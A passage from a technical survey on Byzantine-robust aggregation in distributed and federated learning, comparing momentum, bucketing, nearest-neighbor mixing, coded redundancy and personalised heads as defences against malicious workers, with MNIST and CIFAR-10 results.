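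Another case is the parameter for a rare word, for which most phones send 0. Its coordinate-wise median is 0 unless at least half the phones send something else, so the model never learns the word. With a trimmed mean set for four attackers, the parameter moves only if at least five phones use the word, assuming they all push it in the same direction. If five of 17 phones send 1 and the rest send 0, the trimmed mean is 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the plain average.

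This may explain the trimmed mean's 14.5-point loss on extremely uneven MNIST data with no attackers. When one worker holds nearly all the images of a digit, trimming removes that worker's values. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so the loss is equivalent to misclassifying every image of one digit and almost half the images of another. We can't tell from the overall accuracy whether the errors were concentrated in particular digits.

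Participants could judge an update by its effect on their own test data instead of its distance from other updates. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that neither approach removes the risk. A distance limit loose enough to let a participant learn from unusual honest updates also admits false updates of about the same size. Tests on a participant's own data fail because a participant with enough relevant data to check an update hardly needs it. A hospital that has never treated a certain disease, for example, has the most to gain from other hospitals' data but can't tell whether an update about that disease is correct.

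Raynal and Troncoso conclude that robust rules can't provide the protection they are meant to. This holds the rules to a stricter standard than the theory of κ, which guarantees only that the damage is limited. But their argument does show that the participants who remain exposed are those with the least data of their own. These participants have the strongest reason to join and are the least able to check what they receive.

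## Experiments that make honest workers' messages more alike

A robust rule makes its largest errors when honest messages are far apart. If those errors cause the accuracy loss, bringing honest messages closer together should recover some accuracy, even with the same attackers and task. The theory also predicts that reducing gradient noise will help when noise causes the disagreement but do little when differences in workers' data cause it.

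### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

With local momentum, each worker keeps a running average m, which starts at zero. In every round the worker computes a gradient g on a small batch, updates the average and sends it to the server in place of g:

m ← β · m + (1 − β) · g

The server applies its aggregation rule to these averages and takes a step as usual. If β is 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on.

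Suppose 17 honest workers hold the same data and each draws one example per round. A quarter of the examples have gradient 1 and the rest have gradient 0, so the true gradient is 0.25. Without momentum, the median of the messages is 0 in about 99% of rounds, because at least nine workers would have to draw an example with gradient 1 to change it. With momentum (β = 0.9), each worker's running average settles around 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The median of the 17 averages is then about 0.24, so momentum removes nearly all of the median's error without changing the aggregation rule.

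Now suppose four workers hold all the rare examples. Those four compute a gradient of 1 in every round, and the other thirteen compute 0. Momentum is a running average of each worker's gradients, and because those gradients are identical, the average soon equals the gradient itself. The median is therefore 0 with or without momentum.

In general, momentum multiplies the variance from independent noise by (1 − β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.9 this factor is 1/19, the same reduction as from batches 19 times as large. The variance from heterogeneity does not change. If the honest messages have a variance of 20, momentum lowers it to 2 when 19 of the 20 comes from noise and 1 from heterogeneity, but only to about 19 when those shares are reversed.

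A very long average includes outdated gradients, computed on models the server has since replaced. The momentum theorem of Ruan and colleagues addresses this by setting β = 1 − 32γL. A smaller learning rate γ then lengthens the average but also makes the model move less in each round, so the old gradients stay nearly as relevant. As γ shrinks over a long run, β approaches 1 and the noise disappears from the error floor.

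Momentum also makes it harder for attackers to pass as honest workers. In the ALIE attack, four attackers among 17 workers could shift their messages by 0.29 standard deviations without standing out. If honest workers' messages differ only because of noise, momentum with β = 0.9 divides their standard deviation by 4.4. The same shift is then 1.3 standard deviations, and only about one honest worker in ten would deviate further in that direction. Karimireddy and colleagues gave an early proof that momentum, combined with a suitable robust rule at the server, defeats such shifts, which otherwise accumulate over training.

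The defence works only if each identity belongs to the same worker from one round to the next. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker can't pose as someone else or as several workers. Workers must also take part often for momentum to be useful. A server that samples 50 phones out of a billion will rarely sample the same phone twice, and when it does, the phone's old gradients will be out of date.

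Variance reduction targets the same noise more precisely. In one common version, a worker computes the gradient of each new batch at both the current and the previous model, and uses the difference to update its running average. This roughly doubles the computation per round. Karimireddy and colleagues combined a method of this kind with robust rules and obtained the best possible convergence rate for non-convex losses. But each worker still estimates its own gradient, so workers with different data still send different messages.

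### Separating noise from uneven data

Ruan and colleagues tested the prediction by varying noise and heterogeneity separately. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units on MNIST with 17 workers, using Krum or MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and the two medians. They split the data unevenly among workers with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, or nearly evenly with a concentration of 10. They used batches of one image to get noisy gradients and batches of 64 to get much more precise ones. All the workers were honest in these runs, so any gap between a robust rule and the plain average with momentum came from the rule.

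| Workers' data | Images per batch | Robust rules without momentum | Robust rules with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven | 64 | Clear gap | Almost the same gap |
| Nearly even | 1 | Much worse than the plain average | Close to the plain average |
| Very uneven | 1 | Clear gap | Smaller gap |

The results match the theory in all three settings. Momentum nearly closed the gap when noise was the main cause of disagreement, but had little effect when the main cause was uneven data. The paper presents the outcomes as curves, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A fourth setting with nearly even data and large batches would have been useful, since the theory predicts almost no gap there.

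The experiments under attack don't separate the two causes as clearly. With four Byzantine workers, Ruan and colleagues tried only very uneven data and batches of one. Momentum improved both training loss and test accuracy under label flipping, sign flipping and ALIE, but it never did as well as averaging only the honest workers' messages. The same pattern appeared when they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data and batches of four.

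Gradient noise can do serious harm even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues gave all workers the same unbalanced version of MNIST, in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on, so most of the gradients in a round came from the two most common classes. Models trained with the existing robust rules learned those two classes but not the other eight, because the rules filtered out the rarer gradients, much as the median filtered out the rare examples above.

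Tuning can't remove the part of the floor that comes from heterogeneity. In the theorem of Malinovsky and colleagues for the Muon optimiser, a long run with a small enough step and a long enough momentum average makes the other terms vanish. The bound on the average length of the honest gradient then levels off at

4cδζ / (1 − 4cδB)

Here δ is the share of Byzantine workers that the server allows for, and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. The average distance between an honest gradient and the honest mean is at most ζ plus B times the length of that mean. The remaining term doesn't depend on step size or momentum, but it is zero if ζ is zero. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that Muon has a floor of this height. The paper's experiments do suggest the same cause, since accuracy under attack rose as the workers' data became more alike.

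### Averaging messages from different workers

Every run in the 2023 MNIST study already used momentum with β = 0.9, yet even the best unmodified rule lost 40 points of accuracy under its worst attack. The workers held very uneven data, which probably caused most of the remaining disagreement among their messages. The server has to average across workers to reduce that disagreement.

In bucketing, the server shuffles the messages, splits them into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging two independent honest messages halves their variance, whatever caused it, but one false message spoils its whole group's average. If four of 17 messages come from attackers, grouping them in pairs with one left over gives the rule nine inputs, of which up to four can be bad. The share of bad inputs can therefore rise from 24% to 44%. Groups of three would leave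 six inputs, and the four bad ones could be a majority, so the server can't use groups larger than two. An unlucky shuffle can also pair messages that were already similar, which leaves the variance as high as before.

Nearest neighbor mixing groups similar messages instead. For each message, the server finds the n − f̂ messages closest to it, counting the message itself, and averages them. It then applies the robust rule to the n averages. With 17 workers and f̂ = 4, each average contains 13 messages, so any two averages have at least nine messages in common and can't differ much. Even an average built around a false message contains at least nine honest ones. Finding the neighbors, like running Krum, takes work proportional to n².

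Allouah and colleagues, who invented mixing, compared the two methods in the MNIST study with four Byzantine workers out of 17. The table shows the accuracy under the worst of the five attacks. With no attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
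| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing raised every rule's worst result by 17 to 60 points. The rules still lost 19 to 28 points, mostly from ALIE and FOE. Under label flipping and mimic, every rule with mixing reached at least 93%. The differences among the four rules with mixing are less certain, because results for the same rule and attack typically varied by 3 to 9 points between random seeds.

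Bucketing helped three rules but lowered the geometric median's worst result. That rule's accuracy rose from 58% to 91% under sign flipping but fell from 92% to 40% under ALIE. The fall may occur because bucketing increases the share of bad inputs. In the earlier calculation for bell-curve messages, with 13 honest workers, four attackers moved the geometric median by a squared distance of 0.10 times the honest variance. With bucketing, the four false messages land in four different groups in about two-thirds of shuffles, leaving only five clean groups. The squared error can then reach about 0.9 times the original variance, even though the clean averages are closer together.

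With bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean give identical results because trimming four values from each end of nine leaves only the middle one.

In CIFAR-10 experiments with two attackers among 17 workers, Allouah and colleagues also varied how evenly the data were spread across workers. Under the ALIE attack, bucketing with the coordinate-wise median did no better than guessing, even when the data were spread nearly evenly, and bucketing with the geometric median barely reached 30% accuracy. Mixing did much better, and improved further when the spread was nearly even. Under label flipping with a nearly even spread, training with mixing was almost indistinguishable from training without attackers.

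### Why mixing works better than its guarantee

The guarantee for mixing does not explain these gains. Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has coefficient κ, mixing the messages first gives a coefficient of at most

8f(κ + 1) / (n − f)

When attackers are very rare, this is a large improvement for Krum and the medians. But with 4 attackers among 17 workers, 8f/(n − f) is 2.46, so Krum's bound rises from 8.42 to 23.2. The formula can lower κ only if fewer than one worker in nine is Byzantine, and it lowers Krum's bound only if fewer than about 10% are. With 17 workers, Krum's bound therefore improves only when there is a single attacker, in which case it falls from 6.2 to 3.6.

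A better proof would not fully close the gap, because mixing can make the true worst case worse. In the example that misled MultiKrum, four honest workers send −1, nine honest workers send 0 and four attackers send a number just below 1. Each 0 is slightly closer to the false messages than to the −1s, so its 13 nearest messages are the nine 0s and the four false ones, which average about +0.31. The false messages have the same 13 nearest messages, so mixing turns 13 of the 17 inputs into +0.31. All four rules then return that value, while the honest average is −0.31.

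With mixing, the squared error is 1.78 times the honest variance. Without it, the exact worst-case coefficient is 0.44 for the trimmed mean and 1.6 for the coordinate-wise median, so mixing raises the worst case of both. But mixing also raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 27% to 79%. The benefit must come from messages more ordinary than those in the worst case, as Allouah and colleagues suspected when they suggested that an average-case analysis might capture it.

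The bell-curve calculation is a simple analysis of that kind. It has 13 honest messages with variance V and independent noise in many parameters. The squared distance between any two of them is about 2.17V. The attackers all send the same message, at a distance D from the honest average in a direction unrelated to the noise, so its squared distance from each honest message is V + D².

If D² is above 1.17V, honest messages are closer to one another than to the false ones, so the average built around each honest message contains exactly the 13 honest messages. Thirteen of the 17 inputs then equal the honest average, and all four rules return it without error. To have any effect, the attackers must send messages closer to the honest ones, and they then supply only four of the 13 messages in each average. The squared error is at most about 0.13V with any of the four rules.

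Without mixing, the errors ranged from 0.10V for the geometric median to 1.89V for Krum. Mixing should therefore help Krum most, help the geometric median least and make the four rules perform similarly. The measured accuracies show all three effects. Under ALIE, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%, which fits the slight increase in its calculated error with mixing.

The calculation leaves out heterogeneity, which can place some honest workers further from the majority than the attackers are. Mixing then replaces real data with false messages, as in the example with the −1s. This may explain much of the accuracy loss that remained after mixing.

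### Giving workers overlapping data

A server that hands out the data itself can make the workers' gradients similar from the start. In the coded robust aggregation of Li and colleagues, the server splits the data into M subsets and gives r of them to each worker, so that several workers hold the same subset. Any two workers share about r²/M subsets. Each worker computes the gradient on each of its subsets, divides it by the number of workers who hold that subset, and sends the sum of the results. If every worker were honest, the messages would add up to the gradient on the whole dataset. Since some may not be, the server combines the messages with a robust rule.

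Li and colleagues tested this on a linear regression with 100 workers and 1,000 data subsets of one example each. Without redundancy, each worker would hold ten subsets. If the server assigns subsets at random, the variance among coded messages is roughly proportional to 1/r − 1/M, where r is the number of subsets each worker holds and M is the total number of subsets. Raising r from 10 to 40 cuts the variance to about a quarter but quadruples computation and storage. At r = 1,000, every worker holds all the data, so all honest messages are the same.

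Their theorem also has the error floor fall to zero at that point. The average squared gradient, scaled to one subset, eventually stays below about

√2 · C · h² · (1 − r/M) / (1 − 2√2 · C · (1 − r/M))

Here h is the largest distance between any subset's gradient and the average over subsets, and C² is the aggregation rule's constant in the definition based on the largest honest deviation. The bound applies only if its denominator is positive. When a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, the published constants make the denominator positive only if each worker holds more than 625 of the 1,000 subsets for the trimmed mean, or more than 960 for the coordinate-wise median. Using the trimmed mean's exact κ of 1/3 lowers its requirement to about 390, still far above the 40 used in most of the regression tests.

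The theorem is so demanding because it allows for the worst possible subsets. As r increases from 10 to 40, its bound on the squared distance between messages falls by only 6%, whereas the variance under random allocation falls by about three-quarters.

The experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. With r = 40 and the coordinate-wise median, the regression trained almost as well when 10% of workers flipped the signs of their messages as it did with no attackers. In a test with 20% attackers and more varied data, increasing r lowered the final loss substantially, as the theory predicts.

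On MNIST, 100 workers each received 10 of 100 subsets, and each subset contained images of a single digit. With 20% attackers, the median with this redundancy did better than the plain average, which did better than the median without redundancy. The redundancy took ten times the computation of giving each worker one subset.

In the regression, coded aggregation trained better than a server that was told which workers were honest. That server discarded the attackers' messages and lost the data that only they held. With redundant allocation, honest workers had copies of much of that data. A method can therefore beat the usual benchmark of averaging the honest workers' messages when the server can copy data across workers.

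Full gradient coding uses redundancy to recover the exact gradient. Honest workers who compute the gradient of the same subset at the same model get the same answer, so a majority vote is always right if 2f + 1 workers hold each subset. Other schemes need only f + 1 copies, which ensures that at least one honest worker holds each subset, but they need extra communication and computation at the server to resolve disagreements. With 1,000 subsets and ten attackers among 100 workers, each worker would hold 210 subsets for a majority vote and 110 with f + 1 copies, which is the minimum that Li and colleagues give for exact coding.

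Coded aggregation thus needed four times the normal computation, while exact coding needs at least eleven times. But this comparison used data with no added heterogeneity, for which an approximate answer is most likely to be good enough. With very uneven data, coded aggregation may need more redundancy, while exact coding needs the same amount of computation as before.

Unlike momentum, coding still works if the attackers control different workers in every round, because it doesn't depend on a worker's history. It suits a company that trains on its own machines, can copy data freely and worries mainly about faulty hardware. As Karimireddy and colleagues point out, it doesn't suit federated learning, where the data stays with workers the server can't trust. For example, hospitals that use federated learning to avoid sharing patient records can't send each other copies of those records.

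### Trusted data at the server

A server with its own clean data can compute a reference gradient and compare each worker's message with it. It can also test whether a proposed update lowers the loss on that data, as the validator in Covenant-72B did. These checks can help the server tell an attack from rare but genuine data.

A small trusted sample could be enough in simple cases. With 4 attackers among 17 workers, no rule that uses only the messages can guarantee a squared gradient below 0.11 · G² at the final model. If each honest worker holds a single number and the server has ten trusted numbers drawn at random from the honest workers, training on those ten alone gives an expected squared gradient of 0.10 · G². Ten examples would be useless for training a large neural network, but a somewhat larger sample might still help the server judge the workers' updates.

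However, the sample must resemble the honest workers' data. A validator with only English text may reject a useful update from a worker training on Polish text. The sample is most likely to lack unusual data, which robust rules already tend to discard. In federated learning, the server usually lacks the workers' data by design.

### One model that fits everyone

The error floor from heterogeneity also disappears if one model minimises every honest worker's loss, because G can then be zero.

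Suppose 13 honest workers have the losses ½aᵢ(θ − 5)², with every aᵢ between 1 and 3. Their gradients are aᵢ(θ − 5). When f̂ = f = 4, the trimmed mean of a single parameter always lies between the smallest and largest honest values, so here it is between 1 and 3 times θ − 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each round removes between 10% and 30% of the remaining distance to 5. The model therefore converges to 5 whatever the attackers send, and they can only affect how fast it does so.

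If a very large model fits every example, the gradient noise vanishes at that model too. No model can do this when honest workers' data contradict each other. If one person usually types "morning" after "good" and another types "night", no single model can give each person's next word a probability of 1 unless the earlier text shows who is typing. The same problem arises when two doctors label the same scan differently.

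The limit on B, which measures how much the workers' disagreement grows with the gradient, also remains when the workers share a minimiser. Ruan and colleagues tested the effect of B on a one-parameter problem with 20 honest workers, keeping G at 1. They used an artificial aggregation rule whose error always pointed in a harmful direction and, when squared, was exactly κ times the variance. The final error rose with B², and when κ was larger, training failed at a smaller B². The test confirms the formula, but the rule was designed to fit it, so the result is only weak evidence of how Krum or a median would behave.

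The MNIST runs suggest that a large enough model may not suffice in practice. A network with 200 hidden units can fit nearly all of MNIST's training images, yet a gap remained on uneven data. B² may have been too large, or the large-batch runs may have needed more than 15,000 rounds to reach a model that fits everything.

### Sharing only part of the model

Workers may be able to share most of a model even when they can't share all of it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into two parts. All workers share the representation, which turns raw inputs into useful features, and each worker has its own head, a final linear layer that turns those features into predictions.

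In every round, each worker fits its head to its own data, using the current representation. It then computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the representation and sends the server a running average of these gradients. The server combines the averages with a robust rule and updates the representation. The heads stay with the workers, so differences that a head can absorb no longer appear in the messages. In the keyboard example, the phones could share features that describe the sentence so far, while each phone's head learned whether its owner prefers "morning" or "night".

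Toso and colleagues prove that this leaves no lasting heterogeneity term, provided that one representation fits every honest worker once it has the right head. What remains after many rounds comes from having limited data. Up to constants and logarithms, the squared gradient of the representation is at most

κ · (p/(m · h) + q/m) · v²

where p and q are the numbers of parameters in the representation and in one head, m is the number of examples each worker uses per round, h is the number of honest workers and v² is the variance of the noise in the labels. With 13 honest workers, 1,000 examples each, 1,000 representation parameters and heads of 10, the expression is 0.09κv². With a million representation parameters it is 77κv², so for large networks the guarantee requires a great deal of data from each worker.

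The theorem also assumes that each worker fits its head exactly and has enough examples to do so, which a phone with a few dozen messages may not. The method changes the goal as well, from training one shared model to training a different model for each worker. A keyboard user probably wants that, but a company that needs one model for new customers would still have to choose a head for people whose data it has never seen.
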